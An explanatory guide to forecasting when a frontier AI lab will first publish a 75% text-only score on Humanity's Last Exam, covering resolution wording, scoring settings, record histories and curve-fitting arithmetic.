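# Forecasting when a frontier lab will first report a given score on a hard question-answering benchmark

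## What is being forecast, and what counts as a first report

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed list of questions with an answer key. A tester asks an AI model every question, checks its answers against the key, and reports the percentage it got right. Because the questions stay the same, people can compare this year's models with last year's. AI companies usually report scores on several benchmarks when they announce a new model.

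Forecasters pick a benchmark and a score that nobody has yet published, then estimate when a frontier lab will publish it. That score is the *threshold*. *Frontier labs*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies whose newest models are at or near the best published results. The *first report* is the earliest public statement that a model reached the threshold, made by a source the forecaster agreed in advance to accept.

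A forecaster has to settle what counts as a first report before estimating its date. The estimate then draws on past scores, some method of extending them, how long earlier benchmarks lasted, and the labs' publishing habits.

### Four benchmarks

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Students gathered them from practice exams and similar material online, so nobody picked them for being hard for machines. According to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the test dates from September 2020 and covers 57 subjects, and frontier models had passed 90% by 2024.

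GPQA Diamond is much smaller, with 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Random guessing scores 25%, according to LabIndex. Specialists wrote the questions, and the Diamond subset keeps those that expert checkers got right and most of the skilled non-specialists got wrong. Experts with a PhD score 65% on it, and non-experts with web access score 34%.

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of several hundred original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, with answers a program can check. The problems are divided into tiers, and testers report scores on the hardest tier separately. For example, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives one figure for tiers 1 to 3 and another for the second version of tier 4, which has 43 problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June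 2026).

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the benchmark that matters most here. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a test of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. One question is about how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need an exact short answer. About 14% include an image. Each correct answer adds 0.04 percentage points to the score.

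Early scores on HLE were low because contributors could submit only questions that the models of the day had failed. Text-only questions were tested on six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview. All six had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went on to two rounds of human review.

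As expected, the models used in the filtering scored low on the finished test: GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. They scored above zero because models do not answer the same way every time. A model that solves a question on 30% of its tries has a 70% chance of failing it at the filter. If it fails, the question gets in, and the model then solves it on 30% of later runs. In the same paper, o3-mini, which had no part in the filtering, reached 13.4%. The earliest HLE scores therefore reflect the filter as well as the models' ability, and Phan and colleagues warn against reading progress into small movements near zero.

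### Three dates

A score has a capability date, on which some model exists that would reach it if anyone ran the test properly. It has a measurement date, when the lab runs the test and sees the number. And it has a publication date, when the public can read the number. In order of time:

publication date = capability date + wait until someone measures + reporting lag

where the reporting lag is the time between a lab's first internal measurement and its publication. The forecast is about the publication date and nothing else.

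A configuration option can delay the measurement of a score that a model can already reach. Recent models let the user choose how much effort the model spends on reasoning. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% on HLE with maximum effort and 54.4% one step lower in its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. If the threshold were 54.5%, a tester who tried only the lower setting would have missed that the model could reach it.

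The reporting lag exists because labs use models internally before, or instead of, selling them. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, pointed out that the estimate concerned an internal model newer than Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had just introduced. Outsiders cannot tell when such a model first passed 60% or 70% on any benchmark. Some labs publish no score on a given benchmark, and then the first report has to come from an outside tester, who normally starts after the release.

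People who write forecasting questions choose the publication date because anyone can check it. But that date comes after AI could first achieve the result, so using it to judge when AI gained the ability will overestimate the wait.

### One benchmark, many scores

The *setting* of a score means which questions were asked, whether the model could use tools such as web search, how many attempts it had, and who or what graded the answers. HLE scores vary a good deal with the setting, even for a single model.

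In January 2026 CAIS ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro first, with a score of 38.3%, according to *AI도 쩔쩔맨 ‘인류 마지막 시험’ 공개… 한국인도 출제* (전, 2026), an article in a Korean daily. A month earlier Sup AI (2025), a company that sells a system built on several labs' models, had published results from its own runs of many of the same models. Sup AI gave the models web search, custom instructions and a second try when confidence was low, and it used a random sample of 1,369 of the 2,500 questions.

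| Model | CAIS, January 2026 | Sup AI, December 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 44.66% | 6.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.8% | 29.56% | 3.8 points |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 21.8% | 24.08% | 2.3 points |

The order of the models stays the same and the gaps do not, so a forecaster can't convert one setting into the other by adding a constant. (These are a vendor's numbers, from a press release about its own product. Sup AI states plainly that neither CAIS nor Scale AI endorsed them.)

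Sup AI's system, which sends each question to the models that seem most suited to it and weighs their answers against each other, scored 52.15%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best score as of 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. So in mid-February a person could have cited a source for 38.3%, 48.4% or 52.15% as the record on HLE. The video-call company Zoom keeps a separate ranking for systems with tools, *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, where it complains that the official board leaves tools out and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all get the record wrong when asked.

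Tool use probably matters most. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13% on the text questions, while the company's Deep Research agent, which browses the web, scored 26.6%. Those are different models, so browsing does not explain the whole difference. But HLE's questions are public, and a model with a search engine may find the source literature or even a discussion of the question itself.

The choice between the full set and the text-only questions has mattered less so far. Phan and colleagues print both: o1 got 8.0% on the full set and 7.8% on text alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and 4.3%. The effect could grow. Artificial Analysis counts 2,158 text-only questions among the 2,500, which leaves 342 with images, or 13.7%. If T is a model's text-only score and I its score on the image questions, its full-set score F is

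F = T − 0.137 × (T − I)

A model that scores 75% on the text questions and 55% on the image questions would score 72.3% on the full set. If the threshold is 75%, requiring a full-set score instead of a text-only one could easily delay the first qualifying report by a model generation.

The number of attempts can distort a score more than either. Suppose a model solves a question on 30% of its tries, and the tries are independent. With one attempt, the expected credit is 0.30. With four attempts, it rises to 0.76 (1 − 0.7⁴) if any one success earns credit, and falls below 0.01 (0.3⁴) if all four must succeed. A system can also answer many times and submit its most frequent answer, which helps whenever the wrong answers vary and the right one repeats. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the effect on a different and much easier test. The top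 five models got 96% to 98% on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on groups of four related prompts.

A score can also depend on the grader. Scale AI uses o3-mini to decide whether a reply matches the answer key, and says on its *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard that another grading model or prompt could produce small differences, for instance over how much numerical precision to require. Artificial Analysis uses its own grading model and tolerance.

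A lab chooses the prompt and effort level for its own test and can publish the score on the day it announces the model, when perhaps only selected customers can use it. An independent tester usually has to wait for access, and its score can change after publication. Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5 at 53.3% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*, and at 55.5% in late August. The model was therefore below a 55% threshold in June and above it by late August. These scores may not reflect Fable 5 alone, because it hands requests that trip its safety filters to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Artificial Analysis saw happen in about 8% of tasks.

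### How real questions leave the setting open

Most public questions about HLE ask what the highest score will be on a given date, rather than when a given score will first be reported. Let T be the date of the first report of a score of at least x, and R(t) the highest score published up to date t. Then T ≤ t exactly when R(t) ≥ x, as long as nobody removes an old top score from the list. On the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, forecasters gave a 21% chance that the top score on 18 December 2026 would be from 65% up to 75%, and a 0% chance that it would be higher. Together, these imply a 21% chance that a score of at least 65% would be reported by then.

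The question behind those numbers, Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), is more careful than most. It names a single source, the CAIS dashboard, and a time, 5 p.m. Eastern. But it never mentions tools. It describes HLE as 2,500 questions but refers the reader to a column headed "Text Capabilities Index", which leaves some doubt about whether the questions with images count. It also doesn't explain what happens if the question set changes. The question was written in February, and CAIS released two new versions of HLE in September. Because the question leaves these choices to CAIS, it is easy to resolve, but forecasters have to predict CAIS's editorial decisions as well as the progress of AI.

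Manifold, a site where people bet play money, had a looser question, *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?*, which was to resolve to the best score of "any AI model" on the full set by the end of 2025, as reported on Scale AI's board "or other credible sources". In early December traders put 11% on a score above 50%. On 10 December Sup AI announced its score of 52.15%. Traders could argue either way about whether a combination of several labs' models counted as "any AI model", whether a random sample of 1,369 questions counted as the full set, and whether a company's press release was a credible source, so part of the price had to reflect a guess about how the judge would rule. The description also still listed 3,000 questions, eight months after the organisers had cut the test to 2,500.

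A third market, Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score*, rules out "external assistance" but leaves unclear whether that includes using a search engine. It does not specify the benchmark subset either.

Tighter wording takes only a few lines. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* specifies the multimodal version and Scale AI's board, adds a fallback in case the board goes out of date, and assigns a score exactly on a boundary to the higher bracket. It does not mention tools, but Scale AI's board excludes them, so whether they are allowed is unclear only if the fallback is used.

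### The test itself changes

The January 2025 version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) had 3,000 questions. An intermediate version had 2,700, a count that still appears on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*. On 3 April 2025 the organisers fixed the set at 2,500. They removed errors that the public had reported, as well as questions that a model could answer with a search engine but not without one, if a human check confirmed that the answer was easy to find. They replaced some of these with questions from a reserve pool.

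Scale AI judged that models performed about the same on the old and new sets. That seems right for the scores models were getting then, though the published scores for o1 vary between 8.81%, 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.8%. The share of questions with images rose from about 10% at 3,000 questions to 13% at 2,700 and 14% in the final set. Epoch AI still gives the 10% figure for 2,500 questions, probably carried over from the first version.

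Larger changes came on 17 September 2026, when CAIS released a new edition of HLE-Rolling, a separate copy of the test that its maintainers keep correcting. They have also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. Correcting the answer key should raise scores and adding harder questions should lower them, so nobody can say in advance how a score on HLE-Rolling relates to one on the original.

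HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, was released five days later. By late October, Artificial Analysis had added it to its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. The evaluation has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and models get one attempt at each without tools. The page now lists the original HLE as a legacy evaluation.

The difference between HLE-Diamond and the full 2,500-question set matters a lot for any threshold in the seventies. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, while the top entry on Scale AI's board for the full set was 54.80%. The gap may come partly from the model and partly from the choice of questions. A newspaper that shortened "HLE-Diamond" to "HLE" would appear to report a score of 80% on a test where the official record was 25 points lower.

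### The running example

The event to forecast in this example is the first published score of at least 75% on the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam, answered without tools. In late August 2026, the highest score under these conditions on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 55.5%, which is 19.5 percentage points below the threshold.

1. The test is the 2,500-question version of HLE, and only its 2,158 text-only questions count. At least 75% means 1,619 right answers. Scores on the earlier versions, on HLE-Rolling or on HLE-Diamond do not count, whatever the publisher calls them.
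2. A full-set score counts if it is 78.5% or higher. Even a model with all 342 image questions right would then need at least 1,619 of the text questions. A score with no stated subset counts as a full-set score.
3. The model has no web search, code execution or other tools. It gives one answer to each question, with no vote over several answers and no second try. Any effort level is allowed.
4. The model comes from a frontier lab. A system that combines models from several companies does not qualify. A lab's own safety fallback, like the one in Claude Fable 5, does not disqualify a model.
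5. The accepted sources are the lab that built the model, CAIS, Scale AI and Artificial Analysis. Each may use its usual grader. Leaks, and press reports that cannot point to a publication by one of these four, do not count.
6. The date is the day on which the score first became public. The model need not be on sale by then. If a tester revises the score of an older model upwards past 75%, the date is that of the revision.
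7. The score counts as printed, so a lab that prints only whole numbers and prints 75% has reported 75%. If the publisher corrects the score to below 75% within thirty days, there was no first report.
8. The question has no closing date. Labs and testers may abandon the original HLE for HLE-Diamond before any model gets to 75%, in which case the first report never comes, and a forecast has to keep some probability aside for that.

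## The history of best scores on hard question-answering benchmarks

A forecast for the first 75% on HLE starts from the scores labs and testers have already published. The *record series* gives the best of those scores up to each date, in one fixed setting. It rises in steps and never falls.

Building a history of best scores is clerical work. The forecaster collects every published score with its date and records the question set, the tools, the number of attempts and who ran the test. She drops scores from settings other than the one she is forecasting, sorts the rest by date and keeps only those that beat every earlier score.

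A history of best scores needs to note who ran each test, because results for the same model can differ widely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports 44.4% for that model on the full HLE without tools. Scale AI's results of 1 May 2026 give it 46.4%, and LayerLens, a company that runs its own evaluations, reports 40.6% in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Humanity's Last Exam*. The scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 are further apart. Google lists 40.0%, while LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam* reports 18.6%, probably because the testers allowed different amounts of reasoning. Combining the Opus score from LayerLens with the Gemini score from Google would show a rise of 26 points in two weeks, compared with 4.4 points if both scores come from Google.

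Published scores also change. Anthropic (2026) lowered Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% twelve days after launch, because a better check for cheating had flagged three more answers. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the model first with the old score.

### What a mixed list does to the pace

There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, keeps a dated list of HLE scores. It shows xAI's Grok 4 Heavy at 44.4% in July 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same score in February 2026. In April 2026, it shows Claude Opus 4.7 at 46.9% on the 16th and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 54.0% on the 20th.

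That list mixes scores achieved with and without tools. Grok 4 Heavy used tools, as did Kimi for its 54.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The record without tools more than doubled in nine months, from 25.4% to 56.8%, the fastest progress in HLE's history. A running maximum over the mixed list shows no progress for the same nine months and then a jump of almost ten points within a week. A forecaster who relied on it in March 2026 would have concluded that progress had stopped.

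### HLE without tools

The table below has full-set scores without tools, most of them from the developers.

| Date | Model | Score | Step (points) | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Jan 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | | |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 18.8% | 10.8 | 61 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 20.3% | 1.5 | 22 |
| 5 Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, updated | 21.6% | 1.3 | 50 |
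| 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 25.4% | 3.8 | 34 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37.5% | 12.1 | 132 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 40.0% | 2.5 | 79 |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 44.4% | 4.4 | 14 |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 56.8% | 12.4 | 47 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 59.0% | 2.2 | 63 |

The first score comes from Phan and colleagues. The makers of the first Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 announced those models' scores at launch. The next two Google scores come from a table that Kellogg (2025) copied out in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, and the two scores from February 2026 come from Google DeepMind's page on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score for Mythos Preview comes from an online summary of its system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each model, and the score for Mythos 5 comes from a reader's transcription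 of the later *System Card*.

This history excludes models that can't read images, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which reached 13.4% in early 2025 but has no full-set score. It also excludes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and OpenAI's Pro models, because they work through several lines of reasoning at once before they answer, which is close to the voting that the running example rules out. If Deep Think counted, the record in mid-February 2026 would be the 48.4% that Live Science reported, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would never have held it.

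Six of the nine increases in the record were smaller than five points, and the other three account for 69% of the total rise. The median increase was 3.8 points and the mean 5.7. The time between records ranged from two weeks to more than four months, with a median of 50 days. Some of the small increases may be due to chance. Scale AI reported a margin of ±1.57 points for an early text-only score of 18.57%, and o3's record score was 1.5 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

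Outside testers' best scores were well below this series for part of 2026. On 1 May, Scale AI's best score was 46.4%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That was ten points below the score Anthropic had published three weeks earlier for Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected organisations. In June, Artificial Analysis got 53% for Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the HLE questions, which probably explains part of the six-point gap to Anthropic's own 59.0%. Since the running example accepts developers' own scores, their series is the better one to extend.

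### Points per month

The pace is the rise in the best score divided by the time it took, and it depends on the window chosen. All the windows here end on 9 June 2026, the date of the last record in the table.

| Window | Rise (points) | Points per month |
|---|---|---|
| Since January 2025 | 51.0 | 3.1 |
| Last 12 months | 37.4 | 3.1 |
| Last 6 months | 21.5 | 3.6 |
| Last 3 months | 14.6 | 4.9 |
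| Last 2 months | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The pace drops by more than three quarters when the window shortens from three months to two, because only the longer window includes Mythos Preview's 12.4-point gain. The end date matters just as much. The record rose by 1.8 points a month from January 2025 to 17 November 2025, but by 3.0 points a month if the period ends one day later, when Gemini 3 Pro came out.

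Windows that end on the day of a record also overstate the rate of progress, because they leave out the flat stretch that follows. By late September 2026 the best text-only score had reached 61.4%. That score can't go into the table without the model and the grader, but it is the best available figure for the current record in the running example. It is 2.4 points above June's 59.0%, a gain of about 0.7 points a month over three and a half months.

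The threshold is 13.6 points above 61.4%. Reaching it would take less than three months at 4.9 points a month, a little over four months at 3.1, about a year at 1.1, and more than a year and a half at 0.7. All of these paces come from the same benchmark, measured over different windows, so a forecaster who quotes a single pace should at least say which window it came from. The longer windows deserve more weight here because they average over several large steps instead of depending on whether the window happens to include one.

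### HLE with tools

Systems with web search and code execution have a separate history of best scores. The table leaves out smaller records between the main steps, so readers can use it to estimate the rough pace of improvement but not to count the waits between records.

| Date | System | Score | Points per month since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Feb 2025 | Deep Research (OpenAI) | 26.6% | |
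| 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy (xAI) | 44.4% | 3.5 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 53.0% | 1.2 |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 64.7% | 5.8 |
| 1 Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 65.0% | 0.1 |

The last score is from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which compares several models from that month. This series has hardly changed since April 2026. Mythos 5 scored 64.5% with tools, slightly below Mythos Preview's 64.7%, although it scored higher than Mythos Preview without tools. Because the series is a running maximum, the record stayed at 64.7% until September.

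Tools also add less to the scores of Anthropic's newer models. They added 13.0 points for Opus 4.6, 7.9 for Mythos Preview and 5.5 for Mythos 5. Weaker models still gain a lot. DeepSeek's V4-Pro goes from 42.7% to 60.0% with tools, according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. The stronger models may already know much of what the others have to look up. Stricter measures against finding the benchmark's answers online could also contribute. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked web pages known to discuss HLE, had a second model read the transcripts, and counted an answer as wrong if the model had found it on such a page. The questions the stronger models still miss may also be ones whose official answer is wrong, in which case searching doesn't help.

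The flat stretch is a mild warning for the running example. If the best models stay around 65% with a search engine, there is little reason to expect them to exceed 75% without one. But the flat stretch is only five months long, and all its high scores come from one company.

### The newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. Neither release adds much to the record of best scores on the original HLE. HLE is not among the benchmarks that thezvi lists from OpenAI's main launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first on an overall index that includes HLE-Diamond but not the original HLE.

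On HLE-Diamond, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 72.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 71.3%, both well below Fable 5.2. These scores begin a new series. A forecaster could try to link it to the old one by comparing models with scores on both sets, but few models at the top end have both, so the conversion there would be a guess.

The running example is harder to forecast than it was in June because there are no new scores on the original test. A long wait since the last record usually suggests that progress has slowed, but here the labs may just have moved on to another test.

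### Three other benchmarks

The best scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond have risen from low to near the maximum, so they show what happens to the pace of improvement near the top. Both tables again list only the main steps.

The MMLU scores come from the benchmark's paper and from developers' reports on later models. The prompts for the first four models included a few worked examples before each question. OpenAI's o1 instead reasons at length before it answers.

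| Date | Model | MMLU | Points per month since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 43.9% | |
| Dec 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 60.0% | 1.1 |
| Mar 2022 | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 67.5% | 2.1 |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86.4% | 1.6 |
| Sep 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 92.3% | 0.3 |

Google made the first claim of 90% on MMLU in December 2023, when it announced a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra. The model had produced 32 reasoned answers to each question and usually submitted the most frequent one. When it was tested the same way as GPT-4, with five worked examples and a single reply, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. A question on "the first model to reach 90% on MMLU" would have resolved in December 2023 if its wording allowed the 32-answer method, and not until 2024 if it didn't.

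Scores on GPQA Diamond rose faster. The first score in the table, for GPT-4, is from the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the models' developers published the next five. The last is from a comparison by Vellum, a software company, which describes it as the highest published score.

| Date | Model | GPQA Diamond | Points per month since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 39% | |
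| Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 50.4% | 3.3 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 59.4% | 2.5 |
| Sep 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 77.3% | 6.5 |
| Dec 2024 | o3 (OpenAI) | 87.7% | 3.2 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 91.9% | 0.4 |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.0% | 0.4 |

The largest step, 17.9 points, came with o1, the first of OpenAI's models trained to reason at length. In twelve weeks, it raised the best GPQA Diamond score from just under 60% to well over 75%, the same range the running example still has to cover. That pace is a limited guide, since o1 introduced a new way of training that the labs have already used on HLE.

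FrontierMath Tier 4 is the most extreme case.

| Date | Best score on Tier 4 | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Jul 2025 | about 5% | original, 50 problems |
| early Sep 2026 | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) | version 2, 43 problems |
| 3 Sep 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | version 2, 43 problems |

QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, gives the first score, and Vellum gives the other two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last score to 98%. Scores rose by more than six points a month, twice HLE's pace. However, Epoch AI corrected many problems during this period, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the others. The benchmark has so few problems that each is worth more than two points.

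A very strong model does not necessarily set a record on every benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on HLE with tools, almost eight points below Fable 5.1, in the same month that it solved nearly all of Tier 4.

### Why points per month mislead at both ends

The table that Kellogg copied gives scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on both GPQA Diamond and HLE. The newer model scored 5.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond (86.4% to 91.9%) and 15.9 points higher on HLE (21.6% to 37.5%). The gain on HLE was almost three times as large in points, but errors fell by only 20% there, compared with 40% on GPQA Diamond. Which benchmark had more progress therefore depends on whether progress is measured in points gained or in the share of errors eliminated.

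Most questions on a benchmark are neither the easiest nor the hardest. When a model improves a little, it gains the questions that were slightly too hard for it before, and there are many of these when its score is in the middle of the range. There are few near 0%, because most of the test is still far too hard. Near the top, the only questions left are the hardest ones and those whose official answer is wrong.

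A simple S-shaped curve puts numbers on this. If p is the score as a fraction and k the underlying rate of improvement, then

dp/dt = k × p × (1 − p)

If the rate of improvement k stays constant at 0.2 per month, a model gains just under 1 point a month at a score of 5%, 5 points at 50%, 3.75 points at 75%, and just under 1 point at 95%.

Early HLE scores made progress look slow. o1 scored 8.0%, only 5.3 points above GPT-4o's 2.7%, although it answered about three times as many questions correctly. Mythos Preview later added more than twice that many points in one step. A forecaster in early 2025 who drew a straight line through the GPT-4o and o1 scores would have predicted far too late a date for scores in the 70s. Gains can also look small near the top of the scale. GPQA Diamond scores have risen by only 0.4 points a month since December 2024, but this doesn't show that AI progress slowed,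 because HLE scores rose by 51 points in much the same period.

The stretch from 61% to 75% lies between these extremes. On a curve that ends at 100%, scores rise about four fifths as fast at 75% as at 60%, so assuming a constant number of points per month is only mildly optimistic. If errors in HLE's answer key put its ceiling well below 100%, the slowdown begins earlier.

### How often a new record can arrive

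The record can only change when someone publishes a better model's score, so it helps to know how often that happens. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and it counted 17 changes of leader on that index from February 2024 to June 2026. The median leader kept the lead for about seven weeks. That is close to the median of 50 days between HLE records, though a new leader on the index need not hold the HLE record.

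Records arrive every seven weeks because several labs take turns setting them. No single lab works at that speed. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and then, apart from smaller and specialised models, nothing until Gemini 4 Argon in October. In the HLE table, the record passed to a different company eight times out of nine. The exception is the most recent change, from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. If one company took a large lead, or the others stopped running HLE, the time between records would move closer to the time between that company's own releases.

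The remaining 13.6 points are more than any single step in the table, so if future steps are no larger than past ones, reaching the threshold will take at least two more records. If the next two steps are drawn at random from the nine observed ones, with repeats allowed, they add up to at least 13.6 points in 35 of the 81 possible pairs, or 43%. Every such pair includes at least one of the three big steps. In the other pairs, reaching the threshold takes three or more records. At 50 days each, two records take a little over three months and three take five months, provided that someone still tests new models on the original questions.

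## Fitting a curve to past scores and reading off a date

A forecaster can also assume that the best score follows a smooth curve, rather than drawing future steps at random from past ones. She finds the curve that passes closest to the published scores and extends it until it crosses the threshold. The arithmetic is simple, but she must first make the harder choices of the curve's shape, its ceiling and which scores to include. Each choice can move the date by months.

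### Three curves

Let y be the best score in percent, t the time in months and x the threshold. The simplest curve is a straight line:

y = a + bt, which reaches x at t = (x − a)/b

A straight line rises by the same number of points every month. It eventually passes 100%, so it can only fit scores in part of the middle of the range.

The logistic curve is S-shaped:

y = c / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here c is the *ceiling*, the highest score a perfect solver could get. The score reaches half of c in month m, and k sets the speed. (With c = 100%, this is the curve that the growth rule dp/dt = k × p × (1 − p) produces.) Subtracting y from c gives

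c − y = c × e^(−k(t − m)) / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

and dividing y by that leaves only one exponential:

y / (c − y) = e^(k(t − m))

Taking logarithms of both sides,

ln(y / (c − y)) = k(t − m)

The right-hand side is a straight line in t with slope k. So a forecaster who knows c can transform each score, draw a straight line through the results and read off the date:

t = m + (1/k) × ln(x / (c − x))

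When c is 100%, statisticians call the transformed score the *logit*. If x is at least c, the formula has no solution because the curve never reaches x.

The Gompertz curve, which the actuary Benjamin Gompertz devised in the 1820s to describe mortality, is a lopsided S:

y = c × e^(−e^(−k(t − m)))

The Gompertz curve climbs fastest at about 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic, and approaches the ceiling more slowly. Like the logistic, it can be transformed into a straight line, since −ln(ln(c/y)) = k(t − m).

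### The running example by hand

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, holds the record on HLE's text-only questions at 61.4%. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* lists it first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.1%. Earlier Artificial Analysis scores are available on Price Per Token, a price-comparison site that copied them in the spring of 2026. Its table lists a price beside each score, and the models can be inferred from the prices. The GPT-5 row could also be GPT-5.1, which cost the same, but using the later model's date hardly changes the fit.

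| Date | Months since HLE's release | Model | Score | ln(y/(100 − y)) | ln(y/(80 − y)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Jan 2025 | 0 | o1 | 7.7% | −2.48 | −2.24 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | 2.7 | o3 | 20.0% | −1.39 | −1.10 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | 6.4 | GPT-5 | 26.5% | −1.02 | −0.70 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | 9.8 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.2% | −0.52 | −0.14 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | 16.5 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| 1 Sep 2026 | 19.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 59.1% | 0.37 | 1.04 |
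| 22 Sep 2026 | 19.9 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% | 0.46 | 1.19 |
| Threshold | | | 75% | 1.10 | 2.71 |

The dates are the models' release dates, except for o1, which has the benchmark's date. The data have a gap between November 2025 and June 2026, when several labs published new records of their own.

The fit should exclude o1's score, because HLE's filter lowered it. Including it would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

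With c = 100%, the least-squares line (the line with the smallest total of squared misses) through the other six transformed scores is

ln(y/(100 − y)) = −1.665 + 0.1087t

The threshold's transformed value is 1.099, so t = (1.099 + 1.665)/0.1087 = 25.4 months after January 2025. That is early March 2027.

With c = 80%, the line is

ln(y/(80 − y)) = −1.495 + 0.1350t

and t = (2.708 + 1.495)/0.1350 = 31.1 months, or the end of August 2027. The lower ceiling steepens the line, but it also more than doubles the height at which the threshold sits. The second effect wins.

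Mixing settings would have put both dates later. If the forecaster had used 18.8% for March 2025, 48.4% for February 2026 and 61.4% for September 2026, then extended the slope between the last two, she would have got June 2027 with c = 100% and December 2027 with c = 80%. The February score is from Gemini 3 Deep Think, which the record series leaves out. It was four points above the best ordinary score that month, so using it makes progress since February look slower than it was.

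### How the choice of scores moves the date

The same table gives quite different dates when the forecaster starts the fit later.

| Scores in the fit | Date with c = 100% | Date with c = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, from January 2025 | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| Six, from April 2025 | March 2027 | August 2027 |
| Four, from November 2025 | April 2027 | September 2027 |
| Three, from June 2026 | July 2027 | January 2028 |

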